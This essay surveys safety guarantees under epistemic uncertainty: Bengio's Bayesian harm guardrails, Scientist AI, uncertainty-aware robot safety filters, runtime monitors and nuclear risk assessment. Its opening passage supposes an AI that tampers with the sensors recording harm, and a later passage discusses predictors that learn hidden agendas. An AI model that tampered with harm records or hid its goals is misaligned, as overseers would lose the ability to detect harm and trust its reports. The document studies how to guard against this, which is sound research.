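Bengio and colleagues apply this to an AI system that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record it. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two theories, so a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

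### Testing the guardrail on an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem with ten actions. Each action has a known set of features, drawn from ten possible ones, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An action's average reward is the number of its features on that list, and the noise has a variance of 1. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best action's average reward, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results cover 10,000 episodes.

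Each guardrail rejected any action whose estimated chance of harm was above a limit C. One guardrail, included for comparison, used the true probability of harm. It allowed almost no deaths at low limits but many at C = 0.1, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would add up to a 93% chance of death. The guardrail that used the predictive average allowed no deaths at low limits. At higher limits, the agent died often and generally earned less than it did under the guardrail that used the true probability.

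With α near 0, the guardrail using the second theorem's rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the experiment violates, was about as cautious as the second theorem's rule with a very small α.

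With a prior of 1/1,024 on the true list, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only for α below about 0.00005, and no guarantee for α above about 0.001. In a further test with an agent that acted at random, estimates with larger α were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of those successes came from overestimating the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing harm, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

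The experimenters also drew each hidden list from the agent's own prior, so the test shows how much caution reduces the agent's performance when the prior is right, but does not cover cases where it is wrong.

### When the true model is not on the list

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong if the prior gives the true theory no weight. A coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories, in which the probability of heads is p or 1 − p. If p = 0.6, each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 theory by 1.5, and each extra tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, a difference of 32 between heads and tails is typical, and it puts the odds at about 430,000 to 1 in favour of one false theory over the other. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in each theory. If heads represents harm, a guardrail that has dropped the 0.6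 theory estimates the risk as 0.4 when it is really 0.5.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on an online forum, argues that requiring the true theory to be on the list makes the guarantee circular. Knowing that the list contains it would require checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The note adds that if the true theory is missing, no weaker guarantee holds either. That is slightly overstated, because Bengio and colleagues mention that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. But those theories are closest at predicting the data and may still be badly wrong about harm, so the note is right that the bound itself is lost.

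The objection also applies to sets of probabilities, since a robust bound fails if the true distribution is outside the set. Sets have one practical advantage. An interval from 0.75 to 1.25 kg contains every mass in between, while a smooth prior over the same range gives each exact mass zero probability, so the theorems don't apply as stated. For models with a fixed number of parameters, other results show that the posterior still concentrates around the true value under mild conditions. To get a bound on harm from this, we would also need to show how much the risk can change near that value.

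### Scientist AI

The guardrail is part of a larger plan by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads this work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One component generates theories using a prior that favours short ones. A theory that needs ten extra bits to encode a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without it. Nobody can list all the theories, so a neural network learns to approximate the predictive average over them. As a guardrail, the system would also treat the meaning of a safety rule as uncertain and reject an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible interpretation.

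A network that only approximates the posterior might systematically underestimate harm, perhaps because training has given it unintended goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this risk in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from records that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that fraction. They argue that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly, so the theorem doesn't yet give a numerical bound. *An AI that Predicts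 but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

For epistemic uncertainty, the definition of "dangerous" matters more than the theorem, because the 2026 paper measures danger with the posterior. If the data and the prior give a real hazard a negligible probability, a predictor that ignores the hazard counts as safe. More computing power helps the predictor approximate the posterior, but only more or better data can make the posterior more accurate. The paper does not cover harm from honest mistakes.

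Methods for the computation are also unfinished. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and put inference known only to converge eventually at level 6. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, which requires a bound on what remains unchecked after a finite amount of computation.

Small risks can add up even if the posterior is right. The guardrail in the 2026 paper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with staying silent. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). With a threshold of 0.01, each answer can raise the odds by about 1%. A thousand such increases would multiply the odds by about 22,000, raising a one-in-a-million probability of harm to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a condition on the whole deployment, which developers have to check or assume, and suggest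 dividing a total risk budget among the answers. They also assume that staying silent is the safe option. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but not for a drone in flight, which has to keep acting.

*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests using such a system earlier, as an "Engineer AI" that helps design programs and prove them safe before anyone runs them. Software without any AI would check the proofs, so no one would need to trust the AI's reasoning. However, the theories the proofs start from would still come from data and a prior.

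### Distributions over parameters

A more modest approach keeps the form of the model fixed and puts a distribution only on its parameters. Suppose a robot succeeds at each attempt with probability p, crashes with probability q, and otherwise tries again. It eventually crashes with probability q/(p + q). *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) explains that parametric model checking produces such formulas, which are always ratios of polynomials. A tool does the hard analysis once, to derive the formula, and then only has to insert parameter values. Bayesian learning supplies these values by updating a prior for the transitions out of each state as observations come in.

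*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) studies Markov decision processes whose parameters follow an unknown distribution that can be sampled. In its example, the parameters depend on the weather, and each type of weather has a certain probability. The satisfaction probability is the chance that randomly drawn parameters give a model that meets the specification. It does not measure how badly the other models violate the specification. In the two-model example with a limit of 0.01 per run, the satisfaction probability is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the high-risk model made harm certain on every run, although the average probability of harm would rise from 0.0059 to about 0.10.

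The same probability distribution can describe either aleatory or epistemic uncertainty. The chance of at least one harm in 100 runs is 0.45 if the parameters stand for weather that changes independently from run to run, but 0.19 if they stand for a mass that nobody has measured. The modeller therefore has to state how often the parameters are drawn from the distribution.

*Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2020) deals with the case of a single unknown value. It infers a posterior for the parameters from data, computes the region of parameter values where the required property holds, and adds up the posterior probability inside that region to get a degree of belief that the real system has the property. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) includes a mixed example, in which two parameters both equal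 1/2 with probability 1/10 and otherwise vary uniformly over intervals. As a prior, such a distribution would meet the condition of Bengio and colleagues only if the true values were exactly 1/2.

### The dispute over priors

Critics of the Bayesian approach say that a prior assumes knowledge we don't have. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) uses a common default, the uniform prior, which treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 100 safe runs, the probability that the next run causes harm is 1 in 102, or about 0.0098, under this prior. It is 0.0010 under the two-model prior, and since the data are the same, the difference is due entirely to the priors. The probability of at least one harm in the next 100 runs is about 50% under the uniform prior and 10% under the two-model prior.

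Enough data will often lead people with different priors to similar estimates, but only if each prior gives the true model some probability. After 10,000 safe runs, the uniform prior gives a risk of about 0.0001, while the two-model prior still gives 0.001 because neither of its models has a lower risk. For very rare harms, there may not be enough data for the estimates to agree when someone has to decide whether to deploy the system.

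Bayesians object in turn that a set of models omits how probable each model is, which a decision-maker would want to know. A worst case of 0.05 is the same whether the high-risk model has a probability of 10% or one in a billion. Someone weighing the benefits of a system against the expected number of accidents needs the average over the models. A defender of sets can drop the models that seem too implausible, but deciding which ones to drop requires something like a prior.

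Learning from data is also awkward with sets of priors. Suppose the set allows the high-risk model any prior probability from 0 to 1. After 100 safe runs, or a million, the predicted risk can still be anything from 0.001 to 0.05, because a prior that gives the high-risk model probability 1 still does so after updating. Updating each prior separately can also make an agent abandon its own plans, the problem that infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid.

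A narrower set of priors avoids the first of these problems. If the prior probability of the high-risk model is between 1% and 50%, the predicted risk is initially between 0.0015 and 0.0255. After 100 safe runs, the range shrinks to between 0.0010 and 0.0013, so people whose predictions differed by a factor of 17 now nearly agree. The range also shows how much of the bound comes from the prior, which can't be seen from a single average. Someone still has to justify the limits of 1% and 50%, but this is easier than justifying exactly 10%.

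Bengio and colleagues' second guardrail rule is another compromise. It uses a prior to decide which theories are still plausible, then takes the worst case among them. Anyone who accepts that the true theory had a prior probability of at least 1% can set α just below 0.0005 for a 95% guarantee, even if they disagree with the rest of the prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves open whether Bayesian methods are agnostic enough about the choice of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues say that handling both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty is a key challenge for world models.

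Neither compromise helps with a model that nobody has thought of. A cautious Bayesian can reserve some probability w for "none of the above" and assume that harm is certain in that case. With w = 1%, the average risk in the two-model example rises from 0.0059 to 0.016. w has to be below one in a million to support a risk limit of one in a million. Bayes' rule alone can't reduce w after safe runs, because "none of the above" doesn't assign a probability to the data.

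## A robot with a learned world model and unfamiliar situations

Every bound so far depends on the true model belonging to a stated set or having some prior probability. There is little reason to expect this when a robot learns its world model from camera images, because nobody wrote the model down and the training images can't show everything that might go wrong. The robot then has to notice when its model doesn't cover the situation it is in, and respond sensibly.

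Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter for this purpose. The filter sits between the robot's motors and the person or program controlling them, and replaces actions that look too dangerous. In one test, a robot arm pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. The training data contain only a few of the many ways the tower can fall.

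### How the filter works

The world model has three learned parts. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier, trained on labelled failures, computes a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failure states.

The margin alone isn't enough, since a tower can be certain to fall before any block has dropped. The filter therefore uses reachability analysis, which gives each latent state a safety value

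V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. This is the smallest margin that the robot will meet if it does its best from now on. If V is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. A reinforcement learning algorithm approximates V, along with a fallback controller, from futures that the world model generates. The filter allows an action if the predicted next state has a high enough value, and otherwise uses the fallback controller.

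Those generated futures can be wrong. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid a region that never appeared in the training data. The world model predicts that if the car drives into this region, it will jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted state looks familiar, so a check for unfamiliar states would not flag it.

Seo and colleagues therefore measure how reliable each prediction is. They train five or ten networks, with different random starting weights, to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a bell curve whose width represents the noise it expects, which is the aleatoric part. Disagreement between the networks represents the epistemic part. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the averaged bell curves minus the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart,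 their formula becomes

u = −ln[½(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))].

If the two predictions are 4 cm apart and each network predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. If the standard deviations are 4 cm instead, u is only 0.12.

The filter then treats a state as a failure if the classifier labels it as one or if u exceeds a threshold ε. Reachability analysis handles both cases alike, so the filter also avoids situations that would later force the robot into unfamiliar ones. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot can stop and ask for human help.

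### What the calibration guarantees

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit by ranking past cases. For the Jenga robot, Seo and colleagues kept 30 trajectories out of the training data. They scored each one by the level of uncertainty that at most 10% of its steps exceed, and set ε to the 28th smallest score. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution as those 30, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 31. Its score is therefore at or below ε with probability at least 28/31, or about 90%.

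The guarantee is that, with probability at least 90%, a new trajectory from the same distribution will have an uncertainty of at most ε in at least 90% of its steps. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 30 trajectories, there is about a 4% chance that the true probability is below 80%.

This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the detector will notice unfamiliar ones. A detector that drew a random number at each step instead of using the cameras would satisfy the same guarantee while missing more than nine in ten unfamiliar steps. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data and only one component of the filter, but they also conclude that any step above the threshold can reliably count as unfamiliar. That doesn't follow, because if 5% of familiar steps exceed the threshold and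 one step in a thousand is unfamiliar, about 98% of alarms are false.

A stricter guarantee that every step of a familiar trajectory passes would make the detector worse. The threshold would have to rise to the level of the noisiest step, and Seo and colleagues found that this lets too many unfamiliar steps pass as well.

The assumption about the data is also doubtful once the filter is in use. The calibration trajectories came from the original data collection, but a new operator and the filter's own interventions take the robot to different states, so even the limit on false alarms may not hold.

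### A car, three blocks and a Jenga tower

The simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its equations of motion are known, so Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states are unsafe. In one test, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. The filter still identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A simpler measure that doesn't separate disagreement from noise scored 97% and 88%, so the separation helped only slightly, perhaps because the car's motion contains little noise. The threshold mattered much more, since raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states identified to 43%.

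In another test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the area. The training data were 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones. A filter that guarded only against labelled failures classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the uncertainty-aware filter. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe 63% of the time with the simpler filter and 82% with the uncertainty-aware one. Over all roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, the difference nearly vanished, with 98% for the simpler filter and 97% for the uncertainty-aware one. With 500 random trajectories instead of 50, the two filters were equally accurate. Detecting unfamiliar states therefore helped only when the training data had too few examples of danger.

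The same test shows that unfamiliar states can be safe. A car that swerves around the obstacle may leave the mapped area, which is harmless but unfamiliar. During training, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, which a robot with only cameras could not do.

In the next task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting conditions.

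| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter in the last row succeeded most often. The paper's text suggests that it also had the lowest failure rate, but its rate was 20% and the lowest was 18%, a difference within sampling error. Measuring epistemic uncertainty separately mainly helped the robot finish the task. When the researchers also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the filter for known failures, and 22% with the filter for epistemic uncertainty.

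Seo and colleagues collected 720 trajectories with a real Jenga tower, including 90 failures. They then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the uncertainty-aware filter and in 82% with the filter for known failures. With only 50 replays, the true rate for the uncertainty-aware filter could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, and the blocks were always arranged in nearly the same way. In separate demonstrations, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene changed more drastically. Seo and colleagues don't report how often it halts when it should.

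The experiments are good evidence that the filter prevents many failures. But failure rates of 8% and 20% are far above the limits that guaranteed-safe AI aims for, and Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances.

### Monitors that come from a proof

A hand-written model allows a more precise check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a model already proved safe in dL, the non-probabilistic logic that SdL extends. The proof applies to the real system only if the system fits the model, so ModelPlex generates a monitor that checks whether any run of the model leads from one observation to the next. A theorem prover converts this check into arithmetic beforehand, which makes it fast to run, and proves that the conversion is correct.

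One of their examples is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. The controller chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds, and f may be at most (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. If a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres and ε is 10 seconds, the monitor rejects any inflow above 0.5 litres per second before the valve opens. If the inflow is 0.5 and the tank contains 98 litres after ten seconds, the monitor detects a mismatch, because every run of the model with that inflow ends at 100. The tank may be leaking. It hasn't overflowed, but the proof no longer applies to it.

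Older monitors of this type check only the controller's decisions, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, whereas ModelPlex also checks the physics. Checking the safety limit directly would often be too late, since a car already too close to another may be unable to stop. A monitor can block a bad decision, but it can detect a mismatch between the model and the real system's physics only after it occurs. Mitsch and Platzer can then prove the fallback action safe only if the size of the mismatch has a known limit. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable code and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical model is right, so the monitors check it during operation.

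Sensor errors complicate the check. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) assumes that each reading is within a known distance of the true value. The monitor accepts a pair of readings if at least one possible pair of true values fits the model. This is safe only if the controller chooses actions that are safe for every possible true value.

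Mitsch and Platzer give the example of an aircraft that measures the constant speed of another aircraft to within 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can differ by at most 0.2, so a larger difference refutes the model. But a speed that drifts slowly can pass every comparison of consecutive readings. They therefore add a check that tracks which true speeds are still possible. A reading of 0.45 allows speeds from 0.35 to 0.55, and a second reading of 0.58 narrows the range to between 0.48 and 0.55. If the next reading is 0.70, no constant speed fits all three, although each reading is within 0.2 of the one before.

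### Rejecting a probability model takes time

These monitors can refute a model with one or two readings because the model rules some readings out. A probabilistic model usually rules out very few. If the hovering drone has a variance rate of 0.01, moving half a metre in one minute is a five-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about 6 in 10 million. In a fleet of a thousand drones that all match the model perfectly, it would happen about every 29 hours.

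A monitor can instead accumulate evidence with the betting test that Kueffner and colleagues use for confidence sequences. Suppose the world model gives strong gusts a probability of 1% per step. A gambler starts with £1. Each strong gust triples the gambler's money, and every other step multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. The monitor rejects the model as soon as the money reaches £1,000. If the model is right, the probability that this ever happens is at most one in a thousand.

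If the real probability is 3%, the test takes about 550 steps on average to reject the model. If it is 1.5%, even a bet designed for that value takes about 6,400 steps. A set of probabilities takes longer to reject than a single one because the test has to rule out every member. If the world model allows anything from 1% to 2% and the real probability is 3%, the best bet takes about 3,200 steps. Widening the set makes the bound more likely to be true, but a false bound then takes longer to detect. Until the test rejects the model, the system operates under a bound that may be false.

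The delay is worst when the monitor counts the harm itself. Suppose a model gives crashes a probability of one in a million per step, but the true probability is one in ten thousand. A bet designed for the true rate multiplies the stake by about 100 at each crash, so it needs at least two crashes to reach £1,000. Testing something that the drone measures all the time is much faster. If the variance rate is 0.0184 instead of 0.01, a similar test on the drone's displacements needs only about 65 readings. But this works only if the model's errors affect the quantity that the monitor measures, so a test of ordinary gusts can't show whether the model is wrong about bird strikes.

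### Dietterich's objection

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich argues that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He was replying to *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a 2024 forum post in which David Manheim outlines a way to prove that an autonomous car won't cause accidents. Engineers would verify the basic software, calculate how often the sensors fail, and add simple verified code that blocks any action that violates formal driving rules.

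Dietterich replies that this is standard safety engineering and works for known hazards. But roads also have toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport, so the car must recognise when it is seeing something new. To do that, it must internally represent new things differently from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will. A proof would therefore require quantifying epistemic uncertainty perfectly, which is impossible.

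The point about representations is hard to answer. If the Jenga robot's encoder gives a cracked block and a sound block the same latent state, the ensemble, the threshold and the fallback controller all treat them identically, and no amount of calibration on sound blocks would reveal the problem.

But a safety proof can use an imperfect estimate of the risk, even one that is often much too high, as long as it is never too low. A robot arm with weak motors can't push harder than the motors allow, whoever walks into the room, so a proof based on that limit needs no novelty detection, though it does assume that nobody has replaced the motors. Dietterich is therefore right that any proof about an open world depends on assumptions, but some are much easier to defend than the assumption that a list of what might appear on a road is complete.

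Manheim accepted the general claim but thought narrower proofs were still worthwhile, just as provably secure code is useful even though it can't stop someone from tricking an employee. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim changed the post's title accordingly. The revised post excludes, among other things, lightning, meteors and pedestrians who jump out in front of the car away from a crossing. It explicitly assumes that pedestrians won't do this, but on many streets they do.

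### The reply from guaranteed-safe AI

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answers objections of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, though not on behalf of the other authors. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. For example, it can include a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Ammann repeats the framework paper's argument that every safety strategy rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit, and sees no clear reason to think that this strategy needs more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than others. A monitor can also switch to a cautious backup controller when observations depart from the model.

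A conditional guarantee still needs a monitor to check whether its condition holds. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, objected that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That is mistaken for a conditional guarantee, though it is a fair complaint about anyone who advertises the guarantee without stating the condition.

Ammann's reply is convincing for a model like the water tank, where an engineer can list the assumptions and a monitor can test most of them. It is much weaker for a learned model. The Jenga filter relies on the networks disagreeing wherever the world model is wrong. That assumption is easy to state, but nobody can check it in situations without data. The networks all learned from the same data, so they may share the same mistake. Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the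 measured uncertainty is low.

Ammann also suggests proving safety over short periods, so that the model doesn't have to be right as far ahead. In one design, the verifier only has to show that a backup controller could still recover the system after the next couple of steps. This helps with errors that a monitor can detect at once, but a wrong gust probability that takes 550 steps to detect could undermine hundreds of these short proofs in a row.

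Dietterich thinks the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the organisation that has to keep a system safe after deployment. The framework paper has a partial answer, which Ammann quotes. The verifier could approve a system for a limited time, after which the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. A company that lost its safety staff would then lose the use of the system, provided each renewal required an up-to-date world model. If the company could rerun the old proof on the old model, the system would pass every time.

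## Nuclear reactor risk estimates and the accident record

ARIA names nuclear power and passenger aviation as models for the numerical safety guarantees it wants for AI. Nuclear engineers have calculated accident probabilities since the 1960s, and reactors have now run long enough that researchers can compare those probabilities with the accident record.

Engineers mainly use probabilistic risk assessment to work out what can go wrong in a reactor, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The best-known result is the core-damage frequency, the average number of times per year that a reactor's fuel would overheat badly enough to threaten public health if the radioactivity escaped. Fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying and heating the fuel even after shutdown, so most paths to core damage involve a loss of cooling.

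An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches according to which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to component failures and human errors. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in twenty years on average and has two backup generators. A generator is unavailable if it doesn't start (probability 0.01), if someone has left its fuel valve shut (0.005) or if it is under repair (0.005), which adds up to about 0.02. Both fail with probability 0.0004 if their failures are independent. If the crew restores power in time nine times out of ten, this path damages the core 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 times a year, or twice in a million years. The plant's core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that damage the core.

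The frequency of this path depends heavily on whether the generators fail independently. If 5% of one generator's failures have a cause that also stops the other, the frequency more than triples. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year by multiplying together a 1 in 100 chance of failure for each of three major subsystems.

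### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive assessment of reactor risk, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975, after three years of work by a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. It gave an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in each direction, so the range for a core melt was about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. It also calculated that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 or more people.

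At that time, US commercial reactors of the kinds studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By itself, this record shows with 95% confidence only that the meltdown frequency was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 300 times lower than this bound, and that difference came from its model.

The NRC then appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method to be sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's error bounds, a factor of 5, were far too narrow. They did not offer a replacement.

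Lewis and colleagues' clearest example is a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to shut down a reactor. A single rod fails with probability 1 in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one in every 100 failures of a given rod also involves the other two, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team took the square root of the product of these two figures, which is 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher, and neither average is based on evidence about how rods fail together. Lewis and colleagues recommended giving bounds in such cases instead of a single number, as long as the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

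The committee also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes add almost nothing to the risk. It noted that the team had analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that had cut one of the calculated risks by a factor of ten.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Reviewers who thought the estimate was too high therefore agreed with those who thought it was too low that the study had understated its uncertainty. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis accepted that the findings might be right, although nobody could measure whether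 they were.

After the review, the NRC said it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. Then, in 1979, the Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor. According to a history by the NRC, the accident restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to meltdowns. The study had therefore been useful for understanding how a meltdown might happen, whether or not its estimate of overall risk was accurate.

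### A probability for a frequency

Much of the dispute was about how to express uncertainty in a number that is already a probability. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed distinguishing "frequency" from "probability". A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, which may be imaginary, such as running the same plant for millions of years. A probability measures a state of knowledge, on a scale they define with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a coupon they draw while blindfolded will be numbered 632 or less. In these terms, the frequency of accidents describes aleatory uncertainty, and the probability assigned to each possible frequency describes epistemic uncertainty.

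Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its frequency and the damage it would cause. Since nobody knows the frequencies exactly, they give each one a probability distribution, which produces a family of curves of frequency against damage instead of a single curve. For each level of damage, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the 90% curve shows.

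Critics of the 1975 study objected that no list of scenarios can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply that this is equally true of every alternative to nuclear power. They also add an "other" category to the list and use Bayes' rule to estimate its frequency from the evidence that no such accident has happened yet. They can apply Bayes' rule because they treat the category as a type of accident with an unknown rate, and each possible rate gives a probability of seeing no such accident so far.

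The evidence is weak, though. Lewis and colleagues mention 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with light-water reactors, the most common type. If every rate is equally likely under the prior and no unlisted accident occurs in 659 reactor-years, the mean estimate for "other" is 1 in 659 per year. That is 30 times the 1975 figure for all core melts, and a much lower estimate would have to come from the prior.

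The evidence is also partly circular. Kaplan and Garrick explain that they would have added any unlisted accident to the list after it occurred, so the count for "other" is zero no matter how many accidents were originally missing from it. A fairer method would fix the list in advance and count later accidents that were not on it.

### How regulators handle three kinds of uncertainty

NRC guidance now distinguishes three kinds of epistemic uncertainty, which Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, describe:

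- Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers such as a pump's failure rate. Analysts give each number a distribution and calculate the resulting distribution of the core-damage frequency.
- Model uncertainty concerns the choice between rival descriptions. Analysts usually repeat the calculation with different models. An NRC study of five plants in 1990, for example, reported earthquake risk separately for two competing sets of hazard estimates.
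- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the assessment leaves out, either by choice or because nobody has thought of it. Analysts typically don't quantify it.

In full assessments from the 1980s, the 95th percentile of the core-damage frequency was typically at least about ten times the 5th. This range generally covers only the first kind of uncertainty. The current American standard requires analysts to describe uncertainties but does not require them to quantify them, and most recent licensing submissions give a single estimate.

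The NRC compares its limits with the mean of the distribution. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the 5th percentile is one in a million per year and the 95th is 1 in 10,000. If the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the long upper tail makes the mean 2.7 times the median. This plant would meet a limit of 1 in 20,000 if the limit applied to the mean, but not if it applied to the 90th percentile, which is about 1 in 17,000. NRC staff considered adding a percentile criterion, which would have been closer to a worst case, but settled on the mean, which is the Bayesian average.

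Risk assessments have often had omissions that were recognized only later. The 1975 study gave only a cursory analysis of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant that year, and engineers developed detailed fire models afterwards. Earlier assessments had also mostly ignored reactors that were shut down or at low power. A French study then found that, under some conditions, the core-damage frequency of such a reactor can be comparable to that of a reactor at full power.

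### Counting the accidents

Raju counts eight core-damage accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation through 2012. Other analysts count differently, as the table shows. The estimates by Cochran, Kaiser, and Lelieveld and colleagues are from a list compiled by Siu and colleagues.

| Analyst | What counts | Accidents | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | Damage in any reactor ever connected to the grid | 11 | 8 |
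| Raju | Significant melting of fuel in commercial reactors | 8 | 5.2 |
| Raju, alternative count | The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 3.9 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | Accidents at the top level of the international scale | 4 | 2 |
| Kaiser, 2012 | The top three levels, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 2 |

Siu and colleagues found that assessments of 61 operating US reactors averaged about 0.5 per 10,000 reactor-years and ranged from 0.04 to 1. The worldwide rates are all between 4 and 16 times that average.

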